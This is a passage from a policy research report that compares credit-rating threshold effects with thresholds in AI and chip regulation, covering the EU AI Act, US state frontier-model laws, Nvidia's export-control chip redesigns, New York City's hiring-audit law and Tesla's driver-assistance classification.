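Bongaerts and colleagues call this regulatory certification and distinguish it from shopping. An issuer may ask Fitch to settle a disagreement without expecting special leniency. If issuers are shopping, Fitch should be unusually generous where the stakes are highest, and the researchers found some sign of this too. When Moody's and S&P disagreed, adding Fitch improved a bond's official grade about 65% of the time on average, but about 85% of the time when the two disagreed over whether the bond was investment grade.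 The researchers consider this evidence only suggestive, and point out that an agency that approved bonds without doing research would eventually lose its credibility. The distinction between certification and shopping may matter less to an insurance regulator, since the bond gets a lower capital charge either way and the third rating adds little evidence that it is safer.

*Tiebreaker* cites two earlier studies that found less. Jewell and Livingston (1999) looked for shopping and found none, and Cantor and Packer (1997) could not explain the use of a third agency by shopping or by certification. The main results in *Tiebreaker* depend on the contrast between bonds at the threshold and bonds elsewhere, not on Fitch being lenient in general. This makes the paper better evidence about a boundary than a simple comparison of agencies would be.

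*The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) found that securitised debt rated by only one agency was more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. We would expect this if issuers had hidden less favourable opinions from other agencies, but it indicates inflated ratings in general and doesn't connect them to a particular threshold.

### Ratings better than the agency's own model

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, tested for inflation more directly by comparing an agency's ratings of 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) with the output of the agency's own model. A CDO holds a pool of loans, bonds or other debt and divides the income from it among layers called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first, so the top one can earn an AAA rating even if the assets in the pool are much riskier. A larger AAA tranche lets the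 bank sell more of the pool as nearly riskless.

Griffin and Tang's 2009 draft compares the share of each CDO that was rated AAA with the share that the rating agency's model supported. The actual share was larger in 84% of cases, and by 12.1 percentage points on average. The agency added the most to the weakest deals. In the fifth of deals with the lowest model shares, the model supported an average AAA share of 42.6%, and the agency added another 26.8 points. In the top fifth, where the actual share averaged 85.3%, the agency added almost nothing.

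Griffin and Tang checked several good reasons an agency might have to depart from its model, including experienced managers, insurance and extra collateral, and none explained the pattern. CDOs with larger upward adjustments had worse downgrades later, so the adjustments don't seem to reflect strengths left out of the model.

The draft reports a second departure from the agency's rules. Until the end of March 2007, only 1.4% of AAA tranches met the agency's published limit on default probability for that grade, and more than 90% met only the AA limit. From about April 1, most new deals met the AAA limit exactly, while follow-up reports on older deals followed the earlier practice. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its default limits, the AAA tranches would have received BBB ratings on average and been worth 20.1% less.

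The people who assembled CDOs were unusually well placed to design a deal to get a particular rating. They could use the agencies' software for free, so they often knew the likely rating before they asked for one, and they could change the deal if that rating was too low. Prospectuses typically made particular ratings a condition of the sale. If the bank and the agency couldn't agree, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and might use another agency.

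*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compares two departments of a single agency. The ratings division used more favorable assumptions than the surveillance department, which monitored deals after their sale and had different financial incentives. Because both departments belonged to the same firm, differences in expertise between firms can't explain the gap. Deals for which the ratings division had made more favorable assumptions were more likely to be downgraded. A similar conflict of interest can arise when AI developers pay the people who evaluate their models.

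The agencies denied that they had relaxed their standards. S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress in October 2008 that an SEC examination had found no evidence of S&P compromising its standards to please issuers. He also said that almost no one had foreseen the crisis. An unforeseen collapse in house prices could explain why many ratings proved wrong, but not why they were higher than the agency's own model implied on the day they were issued.

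Griffin and Tang's evidence concerns the AAA threshold within each deal. It does not show inflation around investment grade, and it is hard to extend to ordinary corporate bonds, because they are simpler and companies can't redesign them to suit a rating model.

Evidence on whether corporate ratings are inflated in general is mixed. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became less informative as Fitch gained market share. This is evidence of general inflation, but Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. *Have Rating Agencies Become More Conservative?* (Baghai, Servaes and Tamayo, 2011) found that average ratings for companies with the same characteristics fell by three notches between 1985 and 2009, for example from A+ to BBB+. Both findings could be true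 if agencies became stricter overall but less so where they faced competition. Neither paper shows whether ratings are more inflated near a particular threshold.

Regulation can add to the pressure to inflate ratings. Opp, Opp and Harris (2013) model an agency whose ratings both inform investors and determine how regulators treat them. In the model, rules that favor highly rated securities always increase the volume of such securities, but may make ratings more or less informative. If the regulatory advantage is large enough, the agency earns more by stopping its research and selling high ratings. Investors may then knowingly pay for a rating that contains no information, because the rule still gives it value.

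### Generous ratings just above junk

The best evidence of inflation close to investment grade concerns "prospective fallen angels", companies rated BBB whose finances look more like those of a lower grade. Acharya, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Exorbitant Privilege?*, an earlier version of the study of the Federal Reserve's bond purchases, identify them with a score that the finance scholar Edward Altman developed:

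Z″ = 3.25 + 6.56*W* + 3.26*R* + 6.72*E* + 1.05*B*

Here *W* is current assets minus current liabilities, *R* is retained earnings and *E* is earnings before interest and tax, each divided by total assets. *B* is the book value of the company's equity divided by its total liabilities. A higher score means a stronger company. A BBB company counts as a prospective fallen angel if its score is below the historical median for BB companies. The researchers test companies at other grades the same way, against the median of the grade below.

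They then measure apparent inflation as the number of notches between a company's actual rating and the one its score implies. Companies that pass the test count as having none. By this measure, inflation rose markedly among BBB companies after 2009. At every grade, weak companies were more likely to be downgraded than their stronger peers, but the difference was smallest at BBB, where a downgrade could mean losing investment grade.

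Newell Brands, a maker of consumer goods, is their main example. In 2015 S&P rated it BBB-, while its score implied B. The next year Newell bought Jarden, and its debt rose from 3 to 4.5 times its yearly earnings. Newell promised to bring the ratio down within two to three years. S&P kept the BBB- rating until 2018, by which time the score implied CCC+. Newell became a fallen angel in 2019.

Acquisitions of this kind were common among prospective fallen angels. Companies usually promised to repay the debt and agencies gave them time to do it, but most of the promises were not kept. Companies that had made an acquisition had a close to zero chance of an early downgrade to junk.

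A gap between Altman's score and a rating doesn't prove that the agency was wrong. The score uses a handful of accounting figures, whereas agencies also consider a company's business and plans. They value stable ratings and may wait to see whether a weakness lasts. But these explanations should apply to other grades too, and Acharya and colleagues found the largest gaps and the weakest response at BBB. Share and loan prices also indicated that the vulnerable BBB companies were riskier than their peers, even while they were paying less to borrow in the bond market.

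During the pandemic in 2020, companies with $320 billion of debt fell from BBB to speculative grade, and most of that debt belonged to companies that Acharya and colleagues had already classed as prospective fallen angels. Among vulnerable BBB companies, bond spreads rose by an additional 0.16 percentage points by March for each notch of apparent inflation at the start of the year. The researchers found no such relationship among vulnerable companies rated A or higher. The downgrades alone would be weak evidence of inflated ratings, because the crisis was severe enough to hurt sound companies too. The link between spreads and earlier inflation, and its absence among higher-rated companies, makes the case considerably stronger.

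Contracts can create the same incentive at points on the scale other than the boundary between investment grade and junk. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) examines $900 billion of loans whose interest rates depend only on the borrower's credit rating, so a downgrade costs the agency's own client money. Acharya and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Herpfer and Maturana, which found that agencies were less likely to downgrade companies with such debt, and slower when they did.

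### The riskiest bonds in the tier

Insurers profit from broad tiers in a different way. Under US capital rules, they must hold the same amount of capital against a bond rated A- as against one rated AAA, but the A- bond usually pays more interest. Becker and Ivashina (2015), in *Reaching for Yield in the Bond Market*, found that insurers choose higher-rated bonds overall, in keeping with the capital rules, but favor the riskier bonds within a given rating.

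In their summary, Becker and Ivashina compare insurers with mutual funds and pension funds, which do not face the same capital rules. The comparison covers newly issued corporate bonds rated from AAA to A between 2004 and mid-2007. Of the bonds these three groups held, insurers had 72% of the lowest-yielding quarter and 88% of the highest-yielding quarter. The pattern was similar when the researchers ranked bonds by the price of insurance against default, which makes it less likely that insurers simply preferred bonds that were hard to trade.

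The ratings themselves need not be inflated for this to happen, because any tier that covers a range of risks gives investors room to choose. They can choose between grades, such as AAA and A-, and also between bonds with the same grade. In their 2012 draft, Becker and Ivashina found that insurers still preferred bonds the market considered riskier after taking account of each bond's detailed rating, its maturity and how easily it traded.

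Market prices helped predict which bonds would fall to a lower capital class. Within the insurers' top class, the 25% of bonds that were cheapest to insure against default had a 1% chance of falling in the next three months, compared with 6% for the 25% that were most expensive to insure. The insurers did not earn better returns for taking this risk, which counts against the idea that they had found bargains. The bonds they preferred were more volatile and more exposed to movements in the whole market.

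Insurers with less spare capital preferred such bonds more strongly, as did listed insurers with weaker corporate governance. The preference disappeared in the second half of 2007, as the financial crisis began, and returned in the second half of 2009. Insurers that had taken more of this risk lost more of their stock-market value in 2008.

Issuers benefit from this demand. Becker and Ivashina found that risky companies with investment-grade ratings issued more bonds when insurers were reaching hardest for yield. The demand may also affect the ratings. Acharya and colleagues cite a 2020 model by Goldstein and Huang in which investors who seek the highest yield within a grade can lead agencies to inflate their ratings.

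## Where do AI laws draw their lines, and what changes when one is crossed?

Many rules about bonds refer to the same rating scale, so one downgrade can affect an insurer, an index fund and a lender at once. AI laws have no common scale. The EU classifies most AI products by their purpose and the largest models by their training compute. California and New York use both compute and the developer's revenue. The US federal government wants early access to the most capable models but has not published a precise threshold.

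### The EU's risk categories

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems into four categories. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a short guide to the law, shows them as a pyramid, with prohibited practices at the top, followed by high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and systems the Act does not regulate. The Act prohibits practices such as manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities. The transparency rules require chatbots to disclose that they are not human and deepfakes to be labelled, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

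A system can become high-risk in two ways. It may be part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as a medical device or a lift. Or its use may be listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Within each area, the annex names particular uses, such as filtering job applications or judging whether someone can repay a loan.

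The Act therefore classifies a system by its purpose. The same model can power a high-risk product that ranks job applicants and an unregulated one that sorts invoices. Only the first product's supplier, which the Act calls its provider, must manage the product's risks, check its training data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight, test its accuracy and security, run a quality-management system and assess whether the product complies before selling it.

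### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm. To qualify, a system must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work for someone else's assessment. A tool that converts CVs to a common format could qualify, but one that scores them would not.

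The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically uses personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work, health or behaviour. If the formatting tool started estimating each applicant's reliability, it would be high-risk even if a recruiter used the estimate only as a starting point.

Providers decide whether they qualify for the exemption. They must document their assessment before they put the system on the market, and national authorities can ask to see it. They must also register the system in a public EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping this registration duty. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that registering costs each company €100, for two and a half hours of work. On its assumption that at most 20% of the systems concerned could be exempt, dropping the duty would affect 1,485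 companies and save them €148,500 a year in total. The Parliament and the member states kept the duty in a simpler form, so the public can still see which companies have used the exemption. The Commission has also drafted guidance against circumventing the high-risk rules.

### The 2026 amendments

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act before most of the high-risk duties took effect. The European Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

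The main reason was a lack of technical standards that companies could follow to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026.

The new dates also draw a line between older and newer systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, a system already on the market before its date falls under the high-risk rules only if the provider substantially modifies it afterwards. Suppose two companies sell identical recruitment tools, one from November 2027 and the other from January 2028. Only the second has to comply. Later copies of the first tool are also exempt, as long as its design stays the same. Companies therefore have a reason to launch early and put off redesigns, possibly including ones that would make the product safer. Systems intended for public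 authorities lose this exemption in August 2030.

The amendments also narrowed the product route. A component now performs a safety function only if its intended purpose, which the provider determines, is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. However, a component still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, which limits how much a provider can gain by describing its purpose carefully.

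Third, the amendments extended some of the paperwork relief for small and medium-sized companies to companies with fewer than 750 employees and either annual turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. According to the regulation, lawmakers wanted a smoother transition for companies that outgrow the small-business category. The Commission estimated the saving at about €2,000 per high-risk system. The relief now ends at a larger company size, but it still ends abruptly.

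### What the high-risk category costs

Estimates of compliance costs differ widely. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, its explanatory memorandum put the cost at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together these come to 5% to 9% of the system's value. The 2025 staff document, citing the original impact assessment, gives about €8,000 for documentation and providing information alone.

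DIGITALEUROPE (2026), an industry association that has lobbied for lighter rules, cites much larger figures. It says the Commission estimated that a small or medium-sized company developing a high-risk system could face up to €319,000 in initial costs and up to €150,000 a year after that. These figures probably include company-wide costs, such as setting up a quality-management system. A company with ten high-risk products can spread those costs across them, so the jump is likely to be highest for a small company with its first high-risk product. At the top of the range, it comes close to the €400,000 in the invented example at the start of this report.

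Late standards could raise the cost further. The Commission estimated from a survey of companies that compliance and verification would cost about 34% more without standards.

### The EU's compute line

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate rules. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if it took at least 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, can produce language, images or video, and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. An earlier draft set the figure at 10<sup>22</sup>, according to the law firm DLA Piper. Providers of all such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

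The line for systemic risk, at 10<sup>25</sup>, is a hundred times higher. The Act presumes that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities". The provider must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of the model reaching the line or of learning that it will, according to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce risks of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. These harms include help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Open-source models above the line lose their exemption from some of the documentation duties.

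The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is the same above and below the 10<sup>25</sup> compute threshold, but providers above it face more work and scrutiny. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* adds that the AI Office can restrict a model or order its withdrawal, but prefers to begin with technical discussions.

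A provider can contest the presumption and move its model down a tier, but only by proving that the model's capabilities are too limited to pose a systemic risk. DLA Piper stresses that good safeguards are not enough, because they reduce a systemic risk, and the provider has to prove that the model doesn't pose one.

The law defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve, while the compute threshold stays the same. A model trained with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations was among the most capable in the world in 2023. A provider releasing a model trained with that much compute now might have a good case for rebutting the presumption of high-impact capabilities, unless better training methods had made the model far more capable than its compute suggests.

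The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the line, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts. It may consider the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. Another criterion is high market impact, which the Act presumes if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to the model. In its guidance on AI agents, the Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, but it is unconfirmed whether the Commission has designated any. Its August 2026 announcement on enforcement mentions no designation.

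The guidelines also generally presume that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if its changes use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which few companies could afford. DLA Piper's lawyers report seeing much smaller modifications substantially change what a model can do, so the presumption may miss important changes.

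### Pressure to raise the figure

The Commission can change the 10<sup>25</sup> figure through a delegated act, without a new law. France and Germany wanted it raised to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), a report for the regulatory news service MLex. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

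The Commission included a review of the threshold in its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But as of April it had not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The July amendments did not change the article containing it, so the threshold in the Act is still 10<sup>25</sup>.

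### California, New York and Washington

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU figure. The total includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. These developers must publish a report when they release a new model of this size and must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

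A second line is $500 million in annual revenue. Developers that, together with their affiliates, exceeded it in the previous year count as large developers. They must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarize for the state their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with revenue of exactly $500 million. The maximum under the EU's rules is 3%.

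New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 set its threshold for large developers at $100 million in training spending. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul replaced this with California's tests of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million in revenue, so a developer whose revenue passes $500 million will acquire new duties in both states at once. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and its penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

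A June 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, since the government also used export controls that month to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. If developers don't know where the threshold is, they can't design models to fall just below it, but they also can't plan for the delay.

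### Static and dynamic cliffs in these laws

Most of these lines can produce both kinds of cliff.

| Line | Where it lies | Static cliff | Dynamic cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk uses | A use listed in Annex III, unless exempt | Two similar hiring tools, only one of which profiles people | A provider adds profiling to an exempt tool |
| EU start date for those uses | 2 December 2027 | Identical tools launched just before and just after the date | A provider substantially modifies the older tool |
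| EU systemic risk | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or designation | Models trained with 0.9 and 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Further training passes the line, or the Commission designates a model already in use |
| California and New York, large developers | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million in revenue | Developers with revenue of $490 million and $510 million | A developer's revenue grows past the line |
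| US early access | No published figure | Hard to identify from outside | Officials decide that a new model is covered |

The compute lines are mainly static. A developer chooses how much computation to use and can tell in advance whether a model will cross the line, and the total rises afterwards only if someone trains the model further. A company's credit rating, by contrast, may fall because the economy has weakened, even if the company has done nothing. The closest equivalent in these laws is designation by the Commission, which can follow from a model's popularity or new evidence about its abilities.

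A developer can cross the revenue line as its sales change, but the extra duties begin after a year of high sales, when it can best afford them. A downgrade is harder on a company because it brings new demands just when the company is short of money.

### Why a fixed compute line catches more models each year

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models whose training probably took at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The list runs only to about mid-2025. On it, the largest known training run grew about 22-fold in two years, from an estimated 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for GPT-4, released in 2023, to 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> for xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

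Another 22 models were probably below the line, but Epoch AI could not rule out that they were above it. Many developers don't disclose their training compute, so the researchers often had to infer it from test scores. When they tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model with an estimate of 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> could easily be below the line, and a regulator would need the developer's own records to be sure.

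The number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows for two reasons. First, the largest training runs keep getting larger, by a factor of about 4.6 a year on the trend in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). At that rate, a threshold equal to the compute of the largest model when it is set will be a tenth of the largest model's compute after 18 months and a hundredth after three years. Second, only a few models use close to the largest amount of compute and many more use less, so as training runs grow, a fixed threshold falls in a range where there are more models.

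Epoch AI projected how many notable models would pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold that California and New York use. In its median scenario, past trends continue. In the conservative scenario, investment in training levels off, and in the aggressive one, it booms and spreads across more developers.

| Scenario | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 |
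| Median | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 |

These projections count each major training run once, however many versions a developer builds from it, and include only models notable for their performance, cost, use or influence. These omissions matter most for thresholds well below the frontier. Of at least 324 models that were probably above 10<sup>23</sup> operations in May 2025, only 156 were notable.

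The growing number of models above the line may mean more risk. If a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations could help someone build a weapon in 2023, a similar model can do so now. But a fixed line gradually stops singling out the few most advanced models, which the EU's definition suggests is its purpose. California and New York partly avoid this problem because their heaviest duties also depend on revenue, and far fewer developers will pass $500 million than will train a large model. The EU could raise its line to 10<sup>26</sup>, but if training runs kept growing at the same rate, after about 18 months the new line would be as far below the largest runs as the present one is today.

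## Do companies adjust AI products to stay in a lighter category?

Some companies do. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, redesigned its products to fall just outside US export limits and said openly that they complied. Evidence from other areas is weaker. Few employers in New York City publish the audits required by a law on hiring algorithms, but nobody knows how many employers the law covers. Tesla told California that its driver-assistance software belonged in a lightly regulated category, and it may have been right. Developers could plausibly avoid the EU's threshold for training compute, but there is no public evidence that any have.

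A change counts as threshold gaming only if the company made it in response to the threshold and it left the risk about as high as before. Companies rarely document their motives, and a regulator can judge the risk only if it has evidence other than the measurement used in the rule. In the chip case, both the motive and the risk are unusually clear.

### Chips designed around an export limit

In October 2022 the US restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. According to eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*, the rule covered chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second and perform 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results. The rule applied only to chips that reached both thresholds, so a manufacturer could avoid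 the rule by lowering just one of the two speeds.

Nvidia adapted a chip to new US export rules within about a month. In November 2022 it confirmed that it was offering China the A800, the first reported US processor made to fit the rules, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022). The A800's links ran at 400 gigabytes per second, down from exactly 600 on the A100. Tech Monitor quotes Nvidia as saying that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. Nvidia then cut the link speed of its faster H100 by about half to make the H800, which Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all used, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800*. Fortune (2023) calls the two chips tailor-made for the Chinese market, where Nvidia had expected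 $400 million of sales in a single quarter before the restrictions.

The slower links did limit the chips, but they may not have reduced the risk by much. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency, revised the rule. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that some chips outside the original limits were nearly as good for training AI models as the restricted ones. The agency dropped link speed from the test, and officials said the new rule would cover the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily.

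Nvidia broke no law when it designed a product to meet the government's published threshold. This was still threshold gaming in the sense used here, because the chips' legal treatment changed far more than their usefulness for training.

### How the US redrew the chip thresholds

The 2023 rule kept the old performance limit but expressed it as a single rating, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length of each operation in bits. The old limit of 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second became a rating of 4,800.

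With only that limit, a buyer could have replaced one restricted chip with three smaller ones rated at 1,600 each, so the agency added a test of performance density, the rating divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It also created a tier just below the main restriction, in which an exporter must notify the agency and wait up to 25 days to learn whether it needs a license. The table shows how the 2023 rule would treat three hypothetical data-center chips bound for China, each rated at 1,600.

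| Chip area | Performance density | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 250 mm² | 6.4 | License required and normally refused |
| 400 mm² | 4.0 | Advance notice |
| 550 mm² | 2.9 | Neither |

A manufacturer could still avoid the rule, but only by spreading the same performance over more silicon, which makes each chip more expensive. The rule also exempted chips rated below 4,800 if the manufacturer neither designed nor marketed them for data centers, so a manufacturer could game the rule by changing how it described a chip.

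Nvidia responded with another chip for China, the H20, which fell just short of both thresholds for the notification tier. Its rating was 2,368, and the tier began at 2,400 for chips of its density. Its density was about 2.9, and the tier began at 3.2 for chips with lower ratings. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a license for the H20 anyway.

The Bureau of Industry and Security took a different approach in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of exports to China if a chip's rating is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Chips above either limit still face a presumption of refusal. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), these limits roughly match two existing chips, Nvidia's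 H200 and AMD's MI325X.

The new policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the US when the agency published it, so a manufacturer can't design a new chip to fit the limit. Exporters must explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment. These conditions make gaming much harder, although the limit is more than four times the rating of 4,800 that triggered restrictions in 2023.

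The H200 trade has since stalled for other reasons. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, then stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). China had restricted imports to reduce its dependence on US technology, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

The latest threshold applies to computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security says its rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions by using data centers in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Since November 19, exporters have needed a license to supply advanced chips that they know will go to a data center providing Chinese companies with computing power above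 a combined rating of 12 million. That equals about 570 chips rated at January's ceiling of 21,000 each.

An operator might try to stay below the limit by dividing work among several sites, so the agency adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which share work and data as a single system. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert, advises operators to assess whether the rule would count their sites together and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers. Such advice is normal and lawful, and it shows how quickly companies start planning around a new threshold, but it doesn't show that any operator has gamed this one.

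### A hiring law that employers apply to themselves

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Employers that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tools for race and gender bias every year. They must also post the results and notify applicants about the tools. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They found reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices from 13.

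The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use automated tools, and others may use them in ways the law doesn't cover. Outsiders can't tell these employers apart from those that ignore the law.

The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule conclusions from other evidence. A recruiter might combine a tool's score with an interview and a work sample. The law applies if the score counts for 34% and the other two for 33% each, but not if the interview counts for 34% and the score for 33%. An employer could make that change on paper without changing whom it hires.

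*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) says that employers have "unfettered discretion" to decide whether the law covers them, and that the law does not require them to do anything about a disparity that an audit reveals. Publishing the disparity, however, could help an applicant sue. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes the researchers' warning that lawyers may consider breaking the law less risky for a company than publishing such evidence. Low compliance may therefore reflect decisions to ignore the law as much as efforts to stay outside it.

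Official enforcement has not answered this question. The New York State Comptroller audited how New York City enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, between July 2023 and June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). In the audit, published in December 2025, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). State auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city had found one (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, on the compliance website RiskTemplate, 2026). The city had particular trouble identifying violations by employers that disclosed nothing (Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025).

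WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the city agency responsible has become more aggressive under a new commissioner, though it is describing the agency's work in general. None of these sources identifies an employer that changed a tool, or its description of one, to escape the law. They show that the law made gaming easy and hard to detect, which is weaker evidence of actual gaming than Nvidia's own account of the A800.

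### Tesla's driver assistance

Car makers use a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body, that runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car can steer and brake, but the driver must supervise it constantly. At Level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the person in the driver's seat must take over when the car signals.

California's rules for autonomous vehicles start at Level 3. A company that tests such cars on public roads needs a permit, trained test drivers and $5 million in insurance or equivalent security. It must also report collisions and, once a year, the times the automated system was switched off or a driver took over. Tesla let ordinary customers try unfinished versions of its Full Self-Driving software, which would have been hard to do under these rules.

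In letters to California's Department of Motor Vehicles in late 2020, a Tesla lawyer classified the software's city-driving feature as Level 2. The legal-records site PlainSite published the letters the next year. The lawyer explained that drivers had to supervise the feature and that it could not reliably handle hazards such as road debris, emergency vehicles and construction zones. Tesla expected it to remain at Level 2 after its full release. But in January 2021, chief executive Elon Musk told investors he expected Tesla's cars to drive themselves more reliably than a human that year.

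The department told Tesla in January 2022 that it was reconsidering whether the software fell under its rules for autonomous vehicles, but the case it pursued was about marketing. In December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" had misled buyers, and it threatened to suspend Tesla's sales in the state for 30 days. It dropped the threat in February 2026 after Tesla changed its marketing.

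Despite this finding, Tesla may have chosen the right level. If the cars needed constant supervision, Level 2 was correct and the advertising was misleading. The documents show that Tesla described the same product cautiously to the regulator and ambitiously to investors and buyers, but not that it weakened or relabelled the software to avoid Level 3.

The case also shows a weakness in the scale, which depends on the role the manufacturer assigns to the driver. Software can improve until it rarely needs help and still be Level 2, as long as the manufacturer requires supervision. Drivers may pay less attention as the software improves, so the risk can change while the category stays the same.

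### Why training compute can understate capability

The concern that developers might game compute thresholds rests mostly on reasoning about what they could do. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) explains that a model can be more capable than its legally counted training compute suggests. A developer may improve an existing model with further training on carefully chosen data, or use one model to help train another instead of starting from scratch. It may also let a finished model compute for longer before it answers. The EU's compute total, for example, excludes the computation that a model performs when people use it.

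Pistillo and Villalobos call these techniques potential loopholes but caution that estimates of the savings come from experiments that weren't designed to measure them. The techniques are also ordinary parts of AI development. Most leading models go through some additional training after the main run, so its use is not evidence of a developer's motives. The paper also quotes the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who argued in 2024 that the EU threshold encourages developers to fit models beneath it without making them less dangerous, a prediction nobody has yet tested.

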